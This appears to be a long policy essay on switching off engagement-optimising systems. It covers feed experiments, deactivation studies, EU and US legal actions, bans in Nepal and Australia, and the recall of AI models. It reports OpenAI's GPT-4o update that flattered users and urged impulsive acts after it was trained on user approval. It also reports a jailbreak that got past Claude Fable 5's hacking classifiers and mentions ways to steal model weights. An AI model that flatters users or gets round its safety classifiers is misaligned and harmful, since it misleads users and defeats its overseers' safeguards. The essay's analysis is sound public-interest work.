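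The content of the feed changed too. On Facebook, uncivil posts fell by 43 percent, from about 3.2 to 1.8 percent of the feed. Posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 69 percent, from about 2.6 to 4.4 percent, and political posts rose by 15 percent. A regulator who ordered Facebook to drop its ranking would therefore have reduced incivility but increased users' exposure to untrustworthy sources.

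The researchers found no significant change in how far apart people were on the issues, how much they disliked the other party, or how much they knew about politics. Two related experiments had similar results. Removing reshared posts from people's feeds reduced how much they saw from untrustworthy sources and how much news they learned, but did not change their attitudes. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Brendan Nyhan and his colleagues cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users, and none of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably.

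These results could mean that ranking has little influence on politics, or that its influence was already in place before the experiment started. Natalie Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team, said they didn't know why attitudes had stayed the same, but suggested that three months might be too short, that the platforms had been around too long, or that people had plenty of other sources.

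### Switching X's algorithm on and off

To tell these explanations apart, researchers needed people who were not already using the algorithm. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found them among users who had chosen X's chronological tab. In the summer of 2023 they recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the algorithmic one. Some users switched the algorithm on, others switched it off, and the rest stayed where they were, so the researchers could test the effects of both changes.

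| Change compared with users who did not switch, in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |

All the changes in the "on" column are statistically significant, and none in the "off" column are. The researchers also combined the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved people a small distance, 0.12 standard deviations, in a conservative direction. Switching it off raised the index by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, whereas a reversal would have lowered it by about 0.12. Neither switch changed people's party loyalty or their dislike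 of the other side.

The contents of the feeds suggest an explanation. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed people 58 percent fewer posts from news organisations, 27 percent more from political activists and 20 percent more conservative posts. Users who had switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. After the experiment, these users' chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

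Suppose a user follows 100 accounts, then follows ten activists whom the algorithm recommends. If she goes back to the chronological tab, the algorithm stops choosing which posts she sees, but she still follows the activists, and if they post more than her friends do, they may fill much of her feed. To undo more of the algorithm's effect, X would have to offer to remove the accounts people had followed because of its recommendations, and many users would refuse because they chose those accounts themselves.

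The experiment doesn't prove that persistence explains the whole asymmetry, because nobody switched the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Those who had already chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such traits, but people who change a default may also differ in ways that surveys don't capture. The political effects also seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. The result might have been different if the algorithm had favoured the left, or both sides equally.

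An experiment on a feed can be out of date by the time a journal publishes it. X has rebuilt its ranking system since 2023. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that X published the new code in January 2026, and X's current documentation describes a model based on Grok, its sister company's chatbot. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) covers newer research, which found that the feed prioritised engagement and served more infuriating posts to Democrats.

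### Changing the order without switching off

Another option is to keep personalised ranking but push particular posts down. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) tested this on X, without the company's help, in a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people. Software on participants' own computers could reorder their feeds. It looked for posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, which made up about a tenth of what people saw. In one part of the experiment, with 727 participants, the software showed a randomly chosen group fewer of these posts. In the other, with 529, it showed a randomly chosen group more of them. The remaining participants in each part kept X's own order for comparison.

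The reordering changed how people felt about the other party, which neither switch in the X experiment did. A likely reason is that a chronological feed removes the algorithm's good choices along with its bad ones, while re-ranking targets the posts that researchers expect to do harm.

An earlier study, *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), suggests that a platform can rank such posts lower without losing much of its users' attention. Participants spent about five minutes on a test feed. Those whose feed ranked such posts lower had an average partisan animosity score of 69.3, against 74.8 for those who saw the engagement-based feed, and they stayed just as long. The language model GPT-4 scored the posts, and a version using scores assigned by people worked about equally well.

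Five minutes, or even ten days, is too short to tell whether people stay calmer or whether platforms would keep their users. Someone also has to decide which political posts count as hostile, and a company that re-ranks every feed decides this for the whole public. A chronological feed at least follows a rule that anyone can check.

### Leaving the platform

Closing an account removes both the ranking and the posts from followed accounts, so it might have effects that a chronological feed doesn't. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind, again run with Meta before the 2020 election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, who all spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. About a quarter of them were offered $150 to stay off it for six weeks.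 The others got $25 to stay off for one week, so the experiment measured the effect of five extra weeks.

People who left Facebook reported being slightly happier, less depressed and less anxious. The improvement was 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. This is roughly a fifth of the average improvement in wellbeing from psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy, which is about 0.27. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. Among women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram, the improvement was 0.111, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

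Much of the freed time went to other apps. People who deactivated Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on their phones' apps overall. Those who deactivated Instagram used it for 20 fewer minutes a day and spent all of that time on other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compared using Facebook or Instagram with using other apps, such as TikTok, YouTube and web browsers. It provides little evidence about what would happen if people put their phones away.

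Some evidence suggests that deactivation also has political effects. Gauthier and colleagues note that a 2018 experiment found less political polarisation among people who deactivated Facebook. In 2020, people who deactivated reported fewer votes for Trump, but the difference missed the significance threshold the researchers had set beforehand. This is consistent with the idea that much of a feed's influence comes from the accounts people follow, although leaving a platform also removes friends, groups and advertisements.

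### One user or everyone?

All these experiments changed the feeds or accounts of a small share of users while everyone else's stayed the same. Suppose ranking makes each person 1 point more hostile through their own feed and 5 points more hostile indirectly, because politicians have learned that insults get attention and friends repeat what they have read. If researchers switch off ranking for one person, her hostility falls by 1 point. The other 5 points affect her and the comparison group equally, so the experiment can't detect them. If the company switched off ranking for everyone, hostility might eventually fall by 6 points.

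*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* objects that the 2020 Facebook and Instagram study left out how ranking changes what people choose to post. Narayanan goes further and argues that even a test lasting years would miss collective harms, because damage to democracy affects users in both groups as well as people who never use the platform.

The indirect effect could also go the other way. If every feed were chronological, creators who now compete for reactions would compete to post most often, and the extra misinformation seen in the 2020 study would reach every user at once.

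Researchers have tried to study whole populations instead. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates how a debate would have developed under a chronological feed. Segregation between the debate's camps would have consistently fallen, which would not show up in surveys of individual users, and engagement would have risen in about a third of the months studied. These estimates come from a model, and nobody has tested them by switching off ranking for a whole country.

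A natural experiment comes closer. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), cited by Allcott and colleagues, found that students' mental health worsened as Facebook spread across American colleges in 2004 and 2005. Because whole student communities gained access, the comparison could include users' effects on one another. But Facebook had no news feed then, and we can't infer from its introduction what would happen if it were withdrawn.

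Short tests can also miss effects that take longer to appear. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) tested each kind of feed on Twitter users for a week and found large changes in content but mostly stable attitudes. A longer test can even reverse a result. Facebook found that sending more notifications increased engagement at first but reduced it over a year.

### Wanting a platform gone without leaving it

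People may keep using a product that makes them worse off, although economists often treat continued use as evidence that it benefits them. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen when a popular product also harms people who don't use it. A student who leaves TikTok while her friends stay, for example, may miss their jokes and plans.

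Suppose a student rates her life at 0 in a world without the app. When everyone, including her, uses it, she rates her life at −5, because the app takes up her evenings. If she alone left, she would rate it at −20. She would therefore need compensation of 15 to quit, which the usual method would record as the app's value to her. Yet she would be 5 better off if the app closed for everyone. She stays to avoid a loss, unlike the buyers in Arthur's model of lock-in, who joined the majority because they gained from it.

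The researchers tested the idea in experiments with college students, using real incentives. By the standard measure, TikTok and Instagram made their users better off. When the researchers included the harm to non-users, the result turned negative for both platforms. Many active users also preferred that the platform not exist. College students may depend on these apps socially more than other people do, so the result might not hold for older users. But it shows that a large number of users is weak evidence against closing a service.

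It also shows the limits of an individual off switch. A student who chooses a chronological feed or deletes her account doesn't change what her friends do. Closing one platform for everyone might not free her either. If TikTok shut down and her friends all moved to Instagram, she would face the same choice there, and the deactivation experiments suggest that much of the freed time would go to other apps. To escape the trap, the students would need to leave several platforms together, or someone with authority over all the platforms would need to change their rules at once.

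## Who has made engagement-optimising systems stop, and did it last?

The students in the experiments by Bursztyn and colleagues needed someone to change the apps for everybody at once. A company can do this within hours. Regulators, courts and governments have to make the company act, which has taken from two days to several years. Most have won narrower changes than they asked for, and some of the broadest stops ended within days.

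### Facebook's election measures

Before the 2020 US election, Facebook staff prepared dozens of emergency changes called "break glass" measures. These included limiting live video, no longer recommending political groups, and giving news from trusted publishers a higher ranking. Facebook turned many of them on around the vote, as false claims spread that the election had been stolen. On 4 November a user started a group called "Stop the Steal", which gained more than 300,000 members in about a day before Facebook removed it. Supporters then set up new groups. An internal review later found that 0.3 percent of the people inviting others had sent 30 percent of the invitations, so a few determined users could rebuild much of what Facebook had removed.

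The measures seem to have worked while they lasted. Researchers led by Chhandak Bagchi at the University of Massachusetts Amherst found that users saw about a quarter less news from untrustworthy sources. The measures overlapped with the chronological-feed experiment of 2020, which changes how to interpret its results. Without them, untrustworthy sources might have made up about 3.4 percent (2.6 ÷ 0.76) of the normal Facebook feed instead of 2.6 percent. The chronological feed's share, 4.4 percent, would then have been about 29 percent higher than the normal feed's, rather than 69 percent higher. This correction is rough because the measures covered only part of the experiment.

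Facebook removed many of the measures within weeks. Guy Rosen, the executive responsible for them, said the company had never planned to keep them. He later compared them to closing all of a town's roads because of a threat in one neighbourhood. On 6 January 2021, when a crowd broke into the US Capitol, Facebook switched some of the measures back on. It kept its pause on US political advertising until March and said it would permanently stop recommending political groups. In 2025 its parent company, Meta, dropped its broader policy of showing people less political content. Nobody outside the company could see which measures were on or make it keep them.

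### OpenAI's flattering update

A chatbot can also become an engagement-optimising system if its developer trains it on users' approval. In late April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

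During training, several "reward signals" score the model's answers, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for a tenth of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If it counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes that had looked beneficial separately, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

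The same liking for flattery then made the problem harder to detect. In a trial before launch, users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday they started a rollback, replacing the running version with an earlier one. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. The flattering version had been available for about five days on a service that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

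Retiring the model altogether was much harder. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Some users had come to think of GPT-4o as a friend or partner, and they protested so strongly that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. In January 2026 the company gave two weeks' notice that it would remove the model again, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Given how many people use ChatGPT, that could still mean several hundred thousand. Thousands signed a petition, but OpenAI removed the model from the menu on 13 February.

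The rollback removed an update that users had had for less than a week, whereas by August 2025 they had been using GPT-4o for 15 months. GPT-4o was only one option within a service that kept running, so people can become attached to a single component as well as to a whole platform.

### The European Union and addictive design

In April 2024 TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Adults could earn points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of such a feature before launching it, but the European Commission, which enforces the Act, had not received an assessment. On 22 April the Commission opened a case and threatened to suspend the reward scheme, and two days later TikTok suspended it voluntarily. On 5 August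 TikTok made a legally binding promise to withdraw the scheme from the EU permanently and not to launch a similar one under another name. If TikTok broke the promise, the Commission could fine it without having to prove that the scheme was harmful.

The Commission has made slower progress against features that are central to the main apps. It opened a broader case against TikTok in February 2024 and one against Meta that May. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that the first finding took two years. The Commission concluded that TikTok's infinite scroll, which keeps loading new videos, could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok could be fined up to 6 percent of the worldwide turnover of its parent company, ByteDance, or about $11 billion if ByteDance reached its reported target of $186 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically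 false".

In July 2026 the Commission reached a similar conclusion about Instagram and Facebook, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU* that Meta would have to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face a fine of up to $12 billion. On 6 November the Commission turned to TikTok's recommendations themselves. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them.

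All three findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them before a final decision. After almost three years, the Commission has not yet forced either company to switch off infinite scroll.

### American juries and a New Mexico judge

In the United States, people who say social media harmed them have sued. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube responsible for the depression and anxiety of a young woman who had used their services compulsively as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million and made Meta liable for 70 percent, or $4.2 million, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies have appealed, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal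 Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

An award of damages doesn't require a company to switch anything off. Meta took in about $200 billion in 2025, or $4.2 million roughly every 11 minutes. The pressure comes from the number of similar cases. A Kentucky school district was due to bring the first federal case to trial in June, but YouTube, Snap and TikTok settled on undisclosed terms, according to The Jakarta Post's *YouTube, Snap and TikTok settle school district's social media addiction claims* (2026). Meta settled days later, and a school district in Tucson, Arizona, is due to go to trial in January 2027, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta reaches settlement before first federal social media addiction bellwether trial*. More than two dozen states have also sued Meta.

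New Mexico has obtained the most detailed orders so far. In March a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, $375 million in all. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial on whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning something that harms the community at large. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), he compared the platforms to a factory and the harm to its pollution. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for mental health treatment, and to change how Facebook and Instagram work for people under 18.

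| Feature | What Meta must do for users under 18 in New Mexico |
|---|---|
| Push notifications | Send none from 10 pm to 7 am or during school hours, except messages from contacts and urgent alerts |
| Like counts | Hide them unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Time on the apps | Allow at most 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined |
| Meta's chatbots | Prevent romantic or sexual conversations |
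| Autoplay and infinite scroll | Nothing |
| Recommendation algorithm | Nothing |

The judge agreed that autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations contribute to compulsive use, but he refused to restrict them, partly because they determine how people see other users' posts. An order to change them might have violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Yet he had also ruled that Section 230 did not protect Meta from liability for the design of its platforms, so in his court a company can be liable for harm from a design that he won't order it to change.

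His other reason was that only Meta was in court, and if it alone had to drop features the whole industry uses, teenagers might move to other apps. He thought legislators or the executive should regulate such features for every company. He also found the state's requests about the algorithm too vague to enforce.

The limits the judge did order are fairly mild, and he took most of his measures against compulsive use from Meta's own proposals. The limit of ninety hours a month is about three hours a day, so many teenagers would never reach it. But during the order's five years, Meta can't weaken its existing protections for teenagers unless the state or the court agrees. Nobody had that power over Facebook's measures in 2020. The five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) reported in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*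 that Meta planned to appeal and had no deadline for introducing the new safeguards.

### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, has ordered companies to destroy models built with unlawfully obtained data. Lawyers call this "algorithmic disgorgement", by analogy with making a fraudster hand over the profits. The idea is that a company that deleted only the data would keep what it had gained from them.

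In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, the owner of a photo storage app, delete face recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete algorithms built on data it had collected from children through a diet app without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for security for five years and to delete the images and models it had used to look for shoplifters. Its system had wrongly flagged customers as suspects.

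None of these was an engagement-optimising feed, but a feed's model also learns from personal data, so the same remedy could apply. Its effect would probably not be permanent. Everalbum had already closed its photo app and continued as a face recognition company called Paravision, with a newer model that it said used none of the app users' photos. A social media company could retrain a ranking model on lawfully obtained data, which it collects every day. Regulators also depend largely on the company's own statement that it has deleted every copy.

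An agency that orders a company to stop selling a product can later cancel the order. In 2024 the FTC banned the company Rytr from selling an AI service that wrote customer reviews, which people could use to post fake ones. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the ban, citing the Trump administration's policy of removing obstacles to AI.

### TikTok goes dark in the United States

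In April 2024 Congress gave ByteDance about nine months to sell TikTok's US business or lose access to the American market. Lawmakers feared that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data or influence what they saw, and were not acting on how much time people spent on the app. The law applied to app stores and hosting companies, which could owe $5,000 for every user they helped to reach TikTok. TikTok had 170 million American users, so the penalties could in theory reach $850 billion, and no supplier could safely ignore the law.

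The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, and TikTok shut down its US service the following evening. Hundreds of thousands of Americans had already joined RedNote, another Chinese app. TikTok returned after about 14 hours, when President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcing the law. Apple and Google did not put TikTok back in their stores until February. Trump then postponed enforcement repeatedly for a year, although the law allowed only one 90-day extension, under conditions that TikTok had not met.

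In January 2026 ByteDance transferred control of much of TikTok's US business to a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors, keeping a stake of just under 20 percent. The new company is supposed to retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. The divest-or-ban law changed who controls the feed, but it still recommends videos by predicting what will keep people watching.

### Four days in Nepal

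On 4 September 2025 Nepal's government ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, YouTube and X. The companies had missed a seven-day deadline to register with the authorities. TikTok had registered and stayed online. Many Nepalis got round the block with virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country.

Young people were already using social media to criticise corruption and the luxurious lives of politicians' children, and many saw the block as an attempt to silence them. On 8 September they protested in Kathmandu and other cities, and police killed 19 people. The government lifted the block that night. The prime minister resigned the next day, as crowds set fire to parliament. More than 70 people died in the unrest.

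Anger about corruption had been building for years, so the block was not the only cause. But it cut off services that people used to run businesses, organise and call relatives working abroad, and the government had arranged no substitute. The block gave people a common grievance when they were most inclined to protest.

### Australia's minimum age

Since 10 December 2025 the largest social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Companies that break the law can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but children and parents face no penalty. In the first weeks the platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only about two million people aged 10 to 15, so many children must have had several accounts, and perhaps many of the accounts were unused.

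Surveys of children show a much smaller change. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, asked 10- to 15-year-olds about their social media use shortly before the ban and again about three months into it. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) gives the main results.

| Share of children | Before the ban | After three months |
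|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used one without having an account (the difference) | 33.5% | 39.4% |

The last row assumes that everyone with an account also used it. If so, more than half of the fall in account-holding was offset by a rise in use without an account, which the law doesn't prohibit. For example, a child can watch YouTube without logging in. Using it logged out may reduce personalisation and contact with strangers, but it can also remove parental controls.

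The second survey covered 803 children, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the fall in accounts is probably real. Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reported significant falls on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. Some children may have under-reported their use because they knew about the ban, which would make the true fall smaller.

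Most children who had accounts before Australia's under-16 social media ban still had them or had opened new ones. eSafety blamed weak age checks and is investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Most children also used social media as often as before, while their parents knew less about it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026). *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reported no significant change in children's use of AI chatbots, though almost 22 percent of children were using Pinterest.

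The government has defended the ban by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Many teenagers drink illegally, but the law may still delay them and help parents refuse. It could be years before anyone can tell whether the social media ban does the same, because its main effect might be on children who are now eight or nine and have never had an account. The government plans to double the maximum fine. Challengers have taken the ban to the High Court, where hearings were due in November 2026.

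### Bans, design duties and a choice of feed

Supporters of bans argue that children can't protect themselves from products designed to hold their attention, and that an age limit means parents don't have to refuse alone. An age limit also treats competing platforms alike, which the New Mexico judge could not do. The free-expression objection is strongest against bans, because they block useful and harmful speech together. A 15-year-old who loses an account can no longer use it to post about politics or find a support group. Adults may have to prove their age too, which makes anonymous speech harder. In Nepal, the block also silenced critics of the government that ordered it.

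A duty to change the design leaves every post available. A notification at 8 am can carry the same message as one at 2 am, so a rule about timing restricts very little speech. But critics doubt that design and speech are easy to separate. Reason's *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict* (2026) argues that states describe speech as "product design" to get round Section 230 and the First Amendment. Techdirt, a technology site, calls Meta "a terrible company", but its *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) also warns supporters of the verdicts to consider what else they might be endorsing.

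Judges disagree about which features count as design and which as speech. Judge Biedscheid thought that like counts had little to do with content and ordered Meta to hide them. In September 2025 a federal appeals court reached almost the opposite result on a California law about addictive feeds. It blocked the law's rule on like counts, reasoning that a count of likes is itself a message, but allowed the state to restrict personalised feeds for children.

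The mildest option is to give users the right to a feed that doesn't use their personal data. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to offer one. People who like the personalised feed can keep it, so the free-expression objection is weakest here, though a company can still complain that the state is telling it how to arrange its pages. But few people may use the alternative, just as most X users stayed on the default, ranked feed. Platforms can also make it inconvenient. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop Facebook and Instagram from switching Dutch users back to the personalised feed whenever they reopened the apps, and Meta appealed.

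Letting users choose their feed is worthwhile, but a teenager who picks a different one still has to deal with friends who don't. Bans address that problem directly, if companies enforce them, but they restrict speech the most. Rules on notifications, default settings and hours of use are a middle option, and they would work better if they covered every large platform at once. Their main weakness is that they may leave the most compelling features untouched. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics, told Huamani and Schuettler that the combination of features matters most to children, so the evidence against any single feature will look weaker.

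### One feature or the whole service?

Stopping one feature can provoke less protest than stopping a whole service. When TikTok withdrew its reward scheme, users lost some vouchers but kept their videos and friends, so few had reason to protest. Almost everyone online lost something the same day when Nepal blocked 26 platforms. But some features have been very hard to stop, so the difficulty can't depend only on how much is being stopped.

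| What stopped | How long people had used it | Did the stop hold? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Up to 5 days | Yes |
| TikTok Lite rewards in the EU | Weeks | Yes, under a binding promise |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 15 months | Not at first; OpenAI succeeded six months later |
| TikTok in the United States | More than 6 years | No; it returned within a day |
| 26 platforms in Nepal | Over a decade for the largest | No; they returned after 4 days |
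| Under-16s' accounts in Australia | Over a decade for the largest | Partly |

The stops that held most easily came before people had built habits or businesses around the product, as Collingridge would have predicted. Infinite scroll is only a feature, but companies defend it almost as hard as they would the whole service because it is years old and earns money every time someone keeps scrolling. Users may not protest its removal, but Meta and TikTok can afford to fight it in court for years.

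A ban on a whole service can last when people have an alternative. India banned TikTok in June 2020, two weeks after 20 Indian soldiers died in a border clash with Chinese troops. The app had about 200 million users there, more than in the United States, and the ban remained in force for at least five years. Public anger at China helped the ban last, as did Instagram's launch of its own short-video feed in India within days. The ban removed a Chinese company from the market, but Indians kept watching short videos chosen by an algorithm.

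## Can a deployed AI model be recalled?

A government that withdraws an AI model has to deal with rival products, as India did when it banned TikTok, and sometimes with copies of the model itself. In June 2026, the US government made the AI company Anthropic switch off its newest public model within hours of a legal order. The government could not have switched off a model that people had already downloaded.

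### Where the copies are

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run it. A company that hosts a model keeps the file on servers that it or a partner controls, and customers send requests over a network. Releasing an open-weight model means publishing the file.

| Where the weights are | Who can stop the model | Can outsiders check that it has stopped? |
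|---|---|---|
| The provider's servers | The provider, or a government that can compel it | Partly; customers see their requests fail, but can't tell whether staff still use the model |
| Cloud partners' servers | The provider and each partner | Partly, one partner at a time |
| Downloaded copies | Each person who has one | No; nobody has a list of the copies |
| Modified versions | Each person who runs one | No; a modified model can also be hard to recognise |
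| Stolen files | The thief, or police who find every copy | No |

Stopping a hosted model achieves most of what a recall would, because customers never had a copy. But the developer may have to stop it on several platforms. Anthropic also sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it restored access there separately after the June stop. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to look for internal tools that might still send requests to a suspended model. Some tools switch to the newest model automatically, so a company could depend on a three-day-old model without having chosen it.

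A developer cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of a language model called LLaMA, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but people had already saved them. Researchers at Stanford University then made a modified version, Alpaca, and soon took its public demonstration offline, but they had already published their method, and other people used it to make their own versions.

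If a model's weights are stolen, the owner may not know there is anything to recall. In 2024, researchers at RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including bribing employees. The size of the file gives some protection because large files take longer to copy. For example, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If each weight takes up half a byte, the file is 1.4 terabytes, and copying it at one gigabit a second takes about three hours. If the owner limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, copying takes about 13 days, which gives the owner more time to notice the theft.

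### Three days of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and only selected organisations could use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block apparent requests for help with hacking.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way to get past such safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reconstructs the next day. An official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national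 security threat", which it did not explain. Anthropic did not comply. A letter imposing export controls arrived at 5:21 pm, and by about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable 5, about nine hours after the reported demand and less than five hours after the legal order.

The Commerce Department's order covered only foreign nationals, but it applied to them both inside the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. So it suspended both models for everyone and left its older models running. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

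Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the bypass narrow. It said the bypass essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that the demonstration it had seen exposed a few minor, known flaws. On 30 June Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It said all eight other models it had tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

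The government's account focuses more on Anthropic's response. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access. Nolan also cites a report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. The report gave no evidence for this, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the suspicion with the company.

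Outside critics were divided as well. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the order was far out of proportion because the researchers had asked the kind of question that people defending systems ask every day. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the order "simply cartoonish". The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* was more sympathetic to the government. It argued that Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards, so a national security risk was foreseeable if people could easily get past them.

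Both arguments can be right. Anthropic's comparison suggests that this bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But officials had one day to judge whether it might lead to a worse one, and a pause would have given them time to find out.

The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the stop. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score jailbreaks. The scores would reflect how much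 a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use.

The case shows that a provider can stop a hosted model for everyone within hours, faster than the roughly one day OpenAI took to roll back its flattering GPT-4o update. But the case doesn't show that anyone can withdraw a model's abilities. Anthropic kept the weights, which it would need to bring the model back, and the disputed ability was available throughout from other models, including one from a Chinese company that the US government could not order to stop.

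### Once anyone can download the weights

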